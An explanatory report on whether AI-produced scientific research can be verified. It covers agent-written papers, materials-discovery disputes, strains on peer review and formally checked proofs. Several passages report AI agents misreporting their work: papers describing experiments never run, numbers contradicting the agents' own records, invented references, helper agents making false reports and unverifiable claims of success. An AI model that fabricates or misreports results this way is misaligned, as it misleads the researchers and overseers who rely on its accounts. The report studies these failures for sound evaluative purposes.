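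The figure of one in 100 is only an illustration, because nobody knows what share of the hypotheses that pipelines test is true. The table does show that a wide search is harmless if someone can follow up the hits. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that following up is easier in programming than in medicine. An agent can immediately run tests on a program it writes, but it cannot run a new trial to check a pattern it finds in patient records, so its claims can pile up faster than anyone can verify them.

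### When a model reviews its own work

A critic inside the pipeline could remove some of the errors, but a copy of the model that made them may miss them. Suppose 100 draft papers each contain one serious mistake, half of them careless slips and half caused by the model's misunderstandings, such as of a statistical method. An unrelated reviewer would catch 80 of the mistakes. A second copy of the model might catch 80 per cent of the slips but none of the misunderstandings, so it would find 40. Ten more reviews by further copies would find nearly all 50 slips but still none of the misunderstandings.

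Real models make a less tidy division, and a test from 2026 found that self-review can be fairly harsh.

### Two papers graded by the original authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. The papers were not yet online, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit and a separate computing budget. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

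The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had searched the literature well, run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. Their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor and settled for weak negative findings. One agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

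In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments, as they needed to. In Longino's terms, the criticism had little uptake. The reviews were still too generous, since they mostly rated the papers as weak rejects. Because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether a good one would have received a better review.

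Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some members of the team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They reran one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own agent software. It failed in much the same way, although it found a real-world dataset to work with.

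### Newer models and larger tests

Both companies have since released stronger models. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested some of these on 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed at least one follow-up to their own published or submitted work and listed what a good paper on it would have to establish. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, knowing these requirements in advance and working without a time limit.

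None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. The failed papers most often described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

These figures depend heavily on the marking. A paper failed the integrity check if it failed a single item, and the judge, GPT-6 Astra, marked its own papers along with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from a different company mark 30 of the papers again. It passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had, though it ranked the companies' agents in the same order. The ranking may be more reliable than the number 114, but 30 papers are too few to rule out that GPT-6 Astra favoured its own.

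They also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. Invention was less common. A misplaced number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one, and it is harder to catch because a program that only searches the files for the number would accept 87 to 95 per cent of the misplaced ones.

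Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in the papers by Claude Opus 4.8, yet all 15 papers by the same model failed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. The most likely explanation is that the two projects looked for different things. Kirgis's team looked for attempts to make a result seem better than it was, while the integrity check could fail a paper for one number that nobody could trace. Kirgis's main agents were also told to double-check their helper agents, and caught five false or invented reports before they reached the papers.

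An agent can get the right result without the right explanation. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), agents had to find candidates with a desired property, such as good catalysts, and also rank candidates they had not tested. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Agents failed 129 of 180 trials, and in 34 of those they found enough good candidates but failed the ranking. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a related failure in simulated experiments, where agents obtained the right measurement and then defended general explanations that their own data contradicted.

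*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) reports a starker result on much weaker evidence. Chen gave eight small computing tasks, each lasting a few minutes, to an agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent reported success on all eight, and Chen could verify none. But Chen counted a task as verified only if a logging system held a record of the finished run and its files, and this agent did not have to use that system, so it may have done some of the tasks correctly. When Chen required logging and checked the logs afterwards, five or six of the eight tasks passed (the paper gives both figures). Chen ran each version only once and had designed the checks that performed best.

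*ScientistOne* (2026) has a similar conflict of interest, because its authors compared their own system with four others. They examined 75 machine-written papers. In the worst cases, only 42 per cent of a system's papers reported scores that the authors could confirm, and 21 per cent of a system's references did not exist. They found no invented references in their own system's papers.

### Two automated searches for new materials

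Physical experiments can correct a model's mistakes, but only if someone interprets the measurements correctly. In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California described the A-Lab in *Nature*. Robots mixed powders, heated them and X-rayed the products, while software chose the recipes, partly by learning from published papers, and identified what had formed. The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as new.

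The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues went through the products one by one and concluded in 2024 that none was a new material. Their main objection was that the computer predictions gave each element its own fixed places in the crystal, while in reality similar elements often share places at random. This disordered version is a different material, and chemists have often made it before. The two versions can give very similar X-ray patterns, so software set to look for the ordered one may report finding it when the sample is disordered. Palgrave and Schoop's team thought this had probably happened with about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

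Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better. But he maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The criticism has persisted, and in 2026 Ding and colleagues cited the A-Lab as a case that shows how much "success" depends on reliably identifying the product. Another laboratory could settle whether the A-Lab made a given compound by following the recipe and measuring the product's structure more precisely.

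An earlier automated search held up better. In 2020 researchers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the University of Maryland and elsewhere described CAMEO, a program that used statistical learning, not a language model, to choose which sample to X-ray next. They were looking for a better material for phase-change memory, which stores data by switching a substance between a glassy and a crystalline state. They had 177 mixtures of germanium, antimony and tellurium and wanted the one whose optical properties differed most between the two states.

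CAMEO found a promising mixture after 19 rounds of measurement, which took about 10 hours. Measuring all 177 mixtures would have taken about 90 hours. The difference between the promising mixture's two states was up to three times that of the standard material.

In 2024, engineers at Stanford University built tiny memory cells from thin layers of the new mixture and another compound. The cells switched at about 0.7 volts, which is unusually low, and lasted about 200 million cycles. Some of the CAMEO researchers were co-authors, so the confirmation was not fully independent. But building a working memory cell is a very different test from taking an optical measurement, and a misread X-ray pattern could not have made the cells switch.

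In 2009, the robot scientist Adam identified which yeast genes produce certain enzymes. Its makers then purified the proteins produced by three of the genes and confirmed by hand that they functioned as Adam had concluded. They also found that earlier papers, missing from Adam's database, already supported six of its 20 hypotheses. Those papers were independent evidence that Adam's method worked, but they also meant that the six findings were not new.

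More recent biological results mostly rest on tests that the developers or their partners reported. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, according to CAS, a chemical information service. A mixture of these viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* that Anthropic says laboratory tests have validated proteins that Claude designed to bind to chosen targets. An unrelated laboratory with the sequences could make and test the viruses or the proteins without access to the models.

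### Results that need no trust in the machine

Some results are even easier to check. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which used a language model called Codey to write and improve programs, found a list of 512 strings of eight digits, each digit 0, 1 or 2. No three different strings in the list add up to a multiple of three in every position. The longest such list previously known had 496 strings. Any two strings break the rule with exactly one other string, so a checker only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that this other string is not in the list. A laptop can do this almost instantly, and the check works the same regardless of how many attempts failed first or how badly the model reasoned.

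Mathematical proofs take longer to check, but a reader needs only the proof. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) mentions a problem about factorials from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. An AI system called Aristotle solved it with help from GPT-5, and the mathematician Terence Tao and others verified the solution. Software can also check proofs written in a suitable formal language.

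*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a pipeline that, by default, looks for open problems whose best known answer is a number or object that a program can check exactly. One agent sets up the checking program, and a fresh agent then tries to construct wrong answers that the program would accept. This step catches a faulty checker, but the approach works only where an exact check exists. No such program can confirm that a drug helps patients or that a pattern in a survey is real.

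Even an exact check cannot show that a result is new or who deserves credit for it. Two discoveries in biology were challenged on these questions.

### Who made the discovery?

In February 2025 Google described a test of its AI co-scientist, which is built on Gemini 2.0. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Their experiments showed that the DNA travels in particles that pick up tails from different viruses, which lets the particles enter new species. Before publishing this finding, they asked the system how the DNA spreads. Within two days it produced a list of hypotheses, and the one it ranked highest matched their finding.

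This is good evidence that the hypothesis was right, because a laboratory that had not built the system had already done the experiments. It is weaker evidence of originality. Much of the answer was in a 2023 paper, available to the system, in which the same group reported that the DNA uses virus tails. The system still had to infer that tails from several viruses would explain how the DNA spreads between species.

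A sharper dispute began on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's biologists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. They picked out 3,500 of the enzymes, then narrowed the list to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern somewhat resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

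Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction". It acknowledged, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains, that earlier research had already identified the enzyme. It claimed to have discovered only the pattern and its link to the enzyme. Nobody has yet shown what the system does or that it can edit genes, and the work has not passed peer review.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years and had found the link more than a year earlier. They had not published the finding, but they had used Claude for coding and drafting and had shared key findings with it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later versions of Claude on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them,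 according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). No public evidence shows that Mestre's work reached the model.

If the two groups worked independently, Mestre's claim makes the pattern more likely to be real, though it weakens Anthropic's claim to have found it first. If his findings reached Claude, the two groups' agreement is much weaker evidence, for the same reason that Becquerel's repeat of Niewenglowski's experiment was.

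Other biologists don't need Claude to look for the repeats in the DNA sequences and test what the system does. But they cannot check how much help Claude had without training data and logs that Anthropic holds, and The Irish Times reported that the company's scientists had not described their precise prompts.

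## What happens when papers are produced faster than they can be checked?

Few manuscripts get as much expert attention as the A-Lab paper or the two machine-written papers that Kirgis's team had graded. Journals rely on volunteers to review the millions of manuscripts they receive each year, most of which come from human authors who may have used AI.

### More submissions and fewer willing reviewers

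In *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the economist Achim collects recent figures from publishers' annual reports and arXiv. The table adds MDPI's own count from *Scaling Open Access with Integrity* (2026) and a 2024 total from Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements*.

| | Submissions in 2024 | Submissions in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
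| Elsevier | 3.5 million | over 4.2 million | about 20% |
| Springer Nature | 2.3 million | 3.1 million | over 30% |
| MDPI | about 597,000 | over 669,000 | 12% |
| arXiv | 248,823 | 284,486 | 14% |

Growth in the scientific literature may be speeding up. By one estimate, it was 4 to 6 per cent a year over much of the twentieth century. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News*, reports that journals using ScholarOne, the manuscript system he manages, received 33 per cent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a 17 per cent increase the year before. In machine learning, submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*. The 2025 conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers.

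The submission figures probably exaggerate the growth in new research, although editors still have to deal with every submission. A manuscript that three journals reject and a fourth accepts counts as four submissions. Springer Nature also launched 50 new journals and gained market share in 2025, so some of its growth came from other publishers. It published only about 12 per cent more articles than in 2024, and the worldwide total grew by about 8 per cent.

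Editors are also finding it harder to recruit reviewers. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarises eight years of ScholarOne data. Reviewers accepted 43 per cent of invitations in 2018 and 22 per cent in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled.

These two changes roughly cancel out. In 2018, 100 invitations produced 43 acceptances, and in 2024, 200 invitations produced 44. So the total number of reviews that people agreed to write probably did not fall, and may have risen a little. But the pool of reviewers had grown by about half, so the average reviewer was agreeing to fewer reviews, and those reviews had to cover more manuscripts. Editors seem to have coped partly by rejecting more papers without review. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, reports in *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning* that such rejections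 have surged along with submissions.

### How much of this is due to AI?

Reviewers were declining invitations long before chatbots. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 per cent in 2003 to 37 per cent in 2015. The NeurIPS conference has also grown partly because more people have gone into machine learning.

*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) provides the best estimate of AI's contribution to the growth in papers. According to Achim, it found that authors produced 24 to 89 per cent more manuscripts after they began using language models, depending on the field and the author. If those authors had previously written half of a field's papers, the field's total output would rise by 12 to 45 per cent. AI could therefore account for anywhere from a modest part to most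 of the recent growth at the large publishers. Authors might have written some of the extra manuscripts anyway, because they choose when to start using these tools, perhaps when they have several papers to finish.

Universities that count publications gave researchers a career reason to write more papers well before AI made it easy. *More versus Better*, a 2026 editorial in *Organization Science*, considers incentives and AI together. AI has probably contributed to the recent acceleration, but it cannot explain why reviewers became reluctant in the 2000s.

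Kusumegi and colleagues found that more sophisticated prose was associated with a higher chance of publication for manuscripts written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted ones. Editors can therefore no longer use good writing as a rough sign of careful work. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of gloss" while the argument underneath is weak. According to engrXiv's *Wrap of 2025* (2025), the volunteers who run the engineering preprint server now decline roughly half of submissions, after an influx of papers that sounded technical enough to pass a casual glance.

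### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study that searched 2.5 million papers for such references. It found one or two in each of 2,564 biomedical papers and three or more in another 246. The rate in 2025 was more than 12 times the rate in 2023, having risen far faster than submissions.

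The affected papers are still only about one in 900, although one of the study's authors called the findings "conservative underestimates". They include 28 reports of clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which pool earlier studies and often guide treatment. A paper with a false reference can still reach a true conclusion, but its authors did not read what they cited.

A false reference is one of the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can search for the title. Nearly 3,000 papers contained false references that their authors, referees and editors all missed, so those people are unlikely to have caught subtler mistakes. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6 per cent of the papers (about 45). None of the retractions was for false references, and none of the corrections fixed them. That percentage may rise, because many of the papers were recent and journals are often slow to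 act.

### A fixed number of checks

Suppose experts in a field have time to check 200 claims a year. They can check one in five if researchers publish 1,000 claims that year, but only one in fifteen if researchers publish 3,000. In the table, 36 per cent of claims are false, as in the earlier example of 125 positive results. In the last column, the extra 2,000 claims instead come from a wide automated search in which only 14 per cent of positive results are true.

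| | 1,000 claims | 3,000 claims | 3,000 claims, with 2,000 from a wide search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that experts check | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| True claims | 640 | 1,920 | 920 |
| False claims | 360 | 1,080 | 2,080 |
| False claims that nobody checks | 288 | 1,008 | about 1,940 |

These figures assume that experts choose claims at random and always judge them correctly. When publication triples, the number of unchecked false claims grows 3.5-fold. But the number of true claims also triples, and a reader who picks an unchecked claim at random still has a 36 per cent chance of picking a false one. That chance rises only if the new claims are more likely to be false than the old ones, as in the last column, where it is 69 per cent.

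You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, put the same idea into a formula. The share of claims that a community can check is

capacity / (number of claims × cost of a decisive check)

or 100 per cent if the result is greater than 1. They adjust the cost for how far a check settles the question. A check that takes a week but is only half as decisive as it should be counts as two weeks. Checking a mathematical proof may take months, but it usually settles the matter, whereas a quick simulation may settle very little.

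In the model by You and colleagues, researchers divide their effort between doing sound work and making the work look good, and looking good helps them only when nobody checks. As checks become rarer, researchers put more effort into appearances, and beyond a certain point they put none into sound work. The paper calls this collapse the "default structural destiny" of peer review if the capacity to check stays fixed while AI keeps increasing the number of claims and making sound work easier to imitate.

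That overstates the effect of faster publication, even by the model's own formulas. The reward for making work look good is proportional to the share of claims that nobody checks. When publication triples in the example, that share rises from 80 to 93 per cent, so the reward rises by only a sixth. A field that checks one claim in five therefore already has most of the problem. In the model, AI tools that make weak work look good with little effort matter much more. The model also assumes that authors whose work fails a check lose only the benefit of its appearance, but Sapan Desai lost much more when critics examined Surgisphere's data.

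### Could the gap grow 30,000-fold?

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, suggests that the gap between scientific output and the ability to check it could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. The forecast is based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest tasks an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the estimated time a skilled person would need. Mo cites findings that this length doubled every seven months, then every four months in 2024 and 2025. Over five years, the slower rate gives eight full doublings, or a factor of 256, and the faster rate gives fifteen, or a factor of 32,768. Mo assumes that people's capacity to check stays the same.

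METR measures the length of tasks an agent can complete, not the number of claims it produces. An agent that can work through a two-day problem instead of a one-day problem won't necessarily produce twice as many papers, and might instead produce the same number of better ones.

The forecast also requires much faster growth than has occurred so far. NeurIPS received 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. If submissions had doubled every seven months, it would have received about 380 times as many. At ScholarOne's latest growth rate of 33 per cent a year, submissions would increase about fourfold in five years. Even if that rate doubled every year, they would increase about 117-fold, less than half of Mo's lower figure.

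The forecast could turn out closer to the truth in two ways. At present a person usually has to decide to submit a paper and put their name to it. If people let pipelines submit papers at $15 each, the number could rise much faster than past trends suggest. Longer tasks may also produce work that takes longer to check, although this depends on the work. FunSearch's list of strings, for example, was hard to find but is easy to check. Mo calls the calculation a "simple extrapolation", and its upper figure is a poor basis for planning. Even a fourfold increase would be serious, because the experts in the example could then check only one claim in twenty.

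### Does every paper need checking?

One objection to counting unchecked papers is that scientists ignore most papers, and an error that nobody uses does little harm. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, argue that trying to verify everything would halt research. They use "verification debt" to mean the unfinished checking of claims that people already rely on. A speculative idea creates no debt as long as everyone treats it as speculative. They recommend checking the claims behind the next important decision before anyone makes that decision.

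Suppose people rely on 100 of the 1,000 claims in the example. With 200 checks, experts can examine each of those claims twice. If publication triples but doctors, engineers and other researchers have no more time to read, they may still rely on only 100 claims, and the experts can still check them all. If they come to rely on 300, the experts can check two-thirds of those, which is far better than one in fifteen of all 3,000. The share of relied-on claims that someone has checked matters most, but none of the submission figures measures it.

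In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts on 372 families of problems. Mathematicians were still working through an earlier manuscript, in which the company claimed to have solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Some of the new results have since been revised or withdrawn, according to Celik and Al-Hashimi. Mathematicians don't need to check all of them this year, because anyone who wants to use a result can check it first or wait until someone else has.

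The objection is largely right, but it depends on people checking a claim before they rely on it. The World Health Organization paused part of a trial within days of the Surgisphere paper, and the preprint about AI and materials reached policymakers months before MIT disowned it. People may also rely on a paper without choosing to. A doctor who follows the advice of a systematic review may depend on dozens of studies without having read any of them.

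Someone also has to decide which checks to do first. Zong and Zhang propose giving each possible check a score. They multiply the claim's uncertainty, its importance, how little attention it has had, how well the checker's skills fit it, the checker's independence from the authors, and how much the check would add, then divide by the cost. Under this rule, a first attempt to reproduce a disputed result could easily rank above a tenth summary of a popular paper. They present the formula as a starting point, and a trial would have to show whether anyone can estimate its terms. A claim's uncertainty and importance are hard to judge before an expert has read the paper closely, and there are too few experts to do that reading.

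### When cheap work looks like good work

Achim models an editor with this problem. Researchers know how good their projects are, but the editor can see only each project's scope, meaning how broad and elaborate the submission is. The editor sets a rule for how deeply reviewers will examine projects of each scope. Authors in the model want a deep review because their work counts as established knowledge only once it has passed one.

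Scope is useful to the editor because it takes work to produce. Suppose that a broad project, with the deeper review that comes with it, is worth 6 units more than a modest one to a strong researcher but only 3 more to a weak one. If the extra breadth takes 4 units of work, strong researchers will choose broad projects and weak researchers will not, so the editor can tell them apart. Economists call this costly signalling.

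Now suppose AI cuts the effort needed for the extra breadth to 1 unit. Weak researchers then come out 2 units ahead by producing broad projects too. The editor could demand even broader projects until weak researchers no longer gained by imitating them, but reviewers would have to examine all the additional material. Achim proves that, as production gets easier, preserving the same advantage for broad projects this way eventually requires more reviewer time than any fixed supply can provide.

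The editor's other option is to make imitation less rewarding by reviewing broad projects less deeply and modest projects more deeply. This uses reviewers' time poorly, because an extra hour on the strong research would establish more than an extra hour on the weak research.

Each hour of reviewing therefore achieves less on average. The reviewers are volunteers who give more time when they expect it to contribute more to science, so they now give less, and even less research gets verified. How much less depends on the model's assumptions. In one version, where 10 per cent more reviewing would verify 5 per cent more knowledge, a small loss of verified knowledge becomes about a third larger because reviewers give less time.

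Achim concludes that beyond some level of technology, cheaper research no longer increases the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor always makes the best possible choice. The decline can level off if the editor stops trying to tell researchers apart and treats all submissions alike. Under further assumptions, the decline continues indefinitely.

The result reverses if the editor can see quality directly. Weak researchers then gain nothing by producing broad projects, because the editor knows who they are, and reviewers' time can go where it does the most good. Making papers easier to produce only makes it easier for researchers to take part, so verified knowledge rises or stays the same. The harm in the model therefore comes from the editor losing information rather than from a flood of papers, since the number of researchers is fixed and each has one project.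 Having only 200 checks is a separate problem, and a journal could easily face both.

The model is theoretical, and Achim does not estimate where the turning point lies or whether science has reached it. The finding about polished prose is some evidence that editors are losing a signal, although prose is not the same as scope. The evidence that reviewers are withdrawing for this reason is weaker, because acceptance rates were already falling in 2003 and the total number of reviews on ScholarOne seems to have held up. The model also assumes that AI makes papers easier to write but no easier to review, which may not remain true. On the other hand, it treats authors and reviewers as separate people, when they are mostly the same people and a researcher who writes more papers has less time to review.

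### Disclosure rules and restrictions

The most common response so far has been to require authors to disclose whether they used AI, as most journals now do. *Science* treats undisclosed use as possible misconduct, with penalties that include retraction. But Rock-Torcivia reports that journals mostly take authors at their word, and the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac has listed 1,054 suspected cases of undeclared use. Software meant to detect AI writing is a poor way to enforce the rule, since one study found that such tools wrongly flagged more than half of the writing samples by non-native English speakers.

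Even if all authors fully disclosed their use of AI, editors could not judge from this whether a paper's claims are true, because a careful researcher may use AI to correct her English and a careless one may write nonsense without it. If editors treat disclosure as a bad sign, honest authors will have a reason to stop disclosing.

Some venues have restricted what they accept. The Decoder reported that arXiv's volunteer moderators had received a large number of review articles and position papers in computer science, many of them AI-generated. Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has posted such papers only with proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review (Singh, 2025). This sensibly protects the moderators, but it passes the work to journal and conference reviewers, who are also overloaded. The rule also doesn't cover papers that report new results, where false claims do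 more damage.

### Quotas and fees

A quota would limit how many papers each author may submit to a journal in a year. Authors usually know which of their papers are best, so a quota would make them screen out the weaker ones before an editor has to. It would do less to separate strong researchers from weak ones, because weak researchers would still submit the best of their poor papers. Authors could also evade the quota by sending papers to other journals or submitting under a co-author's name.

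Fees can separate strong researchers from weak ones, but only if they depend on what the author submits. In the example, once AI has made broad projects easy, a weak researcher gains 2 units by choosing a broad project over a modest one, and a strong researcher gains 5. If the journal charges between 2 and 5 units extra for broad projects, only strong researchers will still choose them. A flat fee doesn't change the choice between broad and modest projects, though it may stop some people from submitting at all.

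The fees journals charge are mostly flat. Achim cites a count of 500 economics journals in which 22.6 per cent charged for submission, with a median fee of $143. That may discourage someone from submitting fifty machine-written papers, but it is also much harder for a researcher in a poor country to pay than for one at a rich university. A fee that rises with scope would have the same drawback, and authors could avoid the higher fee by splitting a broad project into several modest ones.

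Achim also considers a market in which authors pay for the reviewer time they use. Researchers with weak projects would then have little reason to buy a long review, and cheaper research would increase the total benefit to authors and reviewers after costs. But journals would have to pay reviewers for the quality of their reviews, and it is much easier to pay by the hour or by the report, which doesn't reward reviewers for being careful.

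### Better screening

If the main problem is that editors cannot tell which papers are good, better information about quality should help most directly. Achim shows that such information becomes more valuable as research gets cheaper to produce, provided that authors cannot fake it. Polished prose no longer meets that condition. Working code and the original data are harder to fake, and a journal could require both before sending a paper to reviewers.

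Any simple test will lose some of its value once authors know about it. If journals start looking up every reference, invented references will soon disappear from weak papers, but the papers will still be weak. You and colleagues mention a 2024 NeurIPS experiment in which an AI assistant helped authors complete the conference's checklist. Authors complied better, but they could also satisfy the assistant with made-up justifications. Screening works better when passing requires doing the research properly, for instance when another team has to get the same result from the authors' materials, but that kind of test is also the most expensive.

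Journals may also be able to find more reviewers. Silverchair found that the methods editors use most to find reviewers work worst, and that people are most likely to agree to review when they already know the editor. It recommends recruiting in neglected regions, especially Southeast Asia. The company sells software and services to publishers, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as one they can manage, but an editor could easily test this advice.

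Much checking also goes to waste because later readers never hear about it. One researcher may check a key step in a proof while preparing a class, and another may run a paper's code to compare it with her own, but nobody records either check. Zong and Zhang want a shared public record of such checks, tied to the exact claim and version of the paper, with credit for the people who did them. Contributors would give their judgement before seeing anyone else's, so that they didn't simply copy the majority view. People could flood this system with poor papers too, so a paper would carry the label "no qualified evaluation recorded" until someone qualified had examined it.

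## Can machines do the checking?

A computer can check every step of some mathematical proofs. Achim's model of journal editing assumes that AI makes research easier to produce but no easier to review, which is already false for these proofs. Machines can also rerun many data analyses and a few kinds of experiment, but they have done much worse at judging whether a finding would replicate.

### Proofs

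Mathematicians write proofs for each other and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Those gaps can hide errors. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that, without expert review, it is hard to establish whether a research-level proof is correct.

A proof assistant such as Lean does not allow gaps of this kind. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. If someone drops a minus sign, a later step no longer follows and Lean rejects the proof. Readers have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to inspect, but not the author, whether human or machine.

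Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, if someone declares 3 and 5 as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), then 3 minus 5 equals 0 in Lean, because the natural numbers include no negatives. A theorem that uses such a subtraction can be valid in Lean and still differ from the theorem in the paper. Lean will also accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes above 2.

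An author can also add an unproved assumption or mark a missing step with the word "sorry". Both are easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a proof relies on. To catch a wrong statement, someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and its definitions closely, which is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, each with a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments using about $2,000 of computation at the company's prices, and later formalised them. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that none of the problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade,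 a claim that Lean cannot check.

A different difficulty arose with the proof that OpenAI announced in September on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. The company said its model spent about 88 hours finding the solution and another 17 formalising and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the formal proof, in the Lean language, did not match the one written for people to read. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but the human-readable proof has not been formally checked.

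### The 722 manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 contained both kinds of proof. OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

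A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on that argument. The company also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit. An attempt to formalise the faulty argument would have failed at the wrong sign.

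Mathematicians have published verdicts on only a small part of the collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell said OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

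Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Formally verifying an unreadable proof can establish that the theorem is true, but it doesn't give other mathematicians a method they can use elsewhere, which is often why they wanted the proof.

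Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This matters little for the formalised results, because failures on other problems don't make a checked proof less valid, but it matters more for the unformalised ones. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 2,000 correctly and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 3 per cent of the rest. Then 60 of its 2,060 claimed solutions are wrong, or about 3 per cent. If it solves only 400 correctly, the same error rate produces 108 wrong proofs among 508 claimed solutions, or about one in five. Readers therefore need to know how the model did on the problems OpenAI left out when deciding whether to rely on an unformalised proof.

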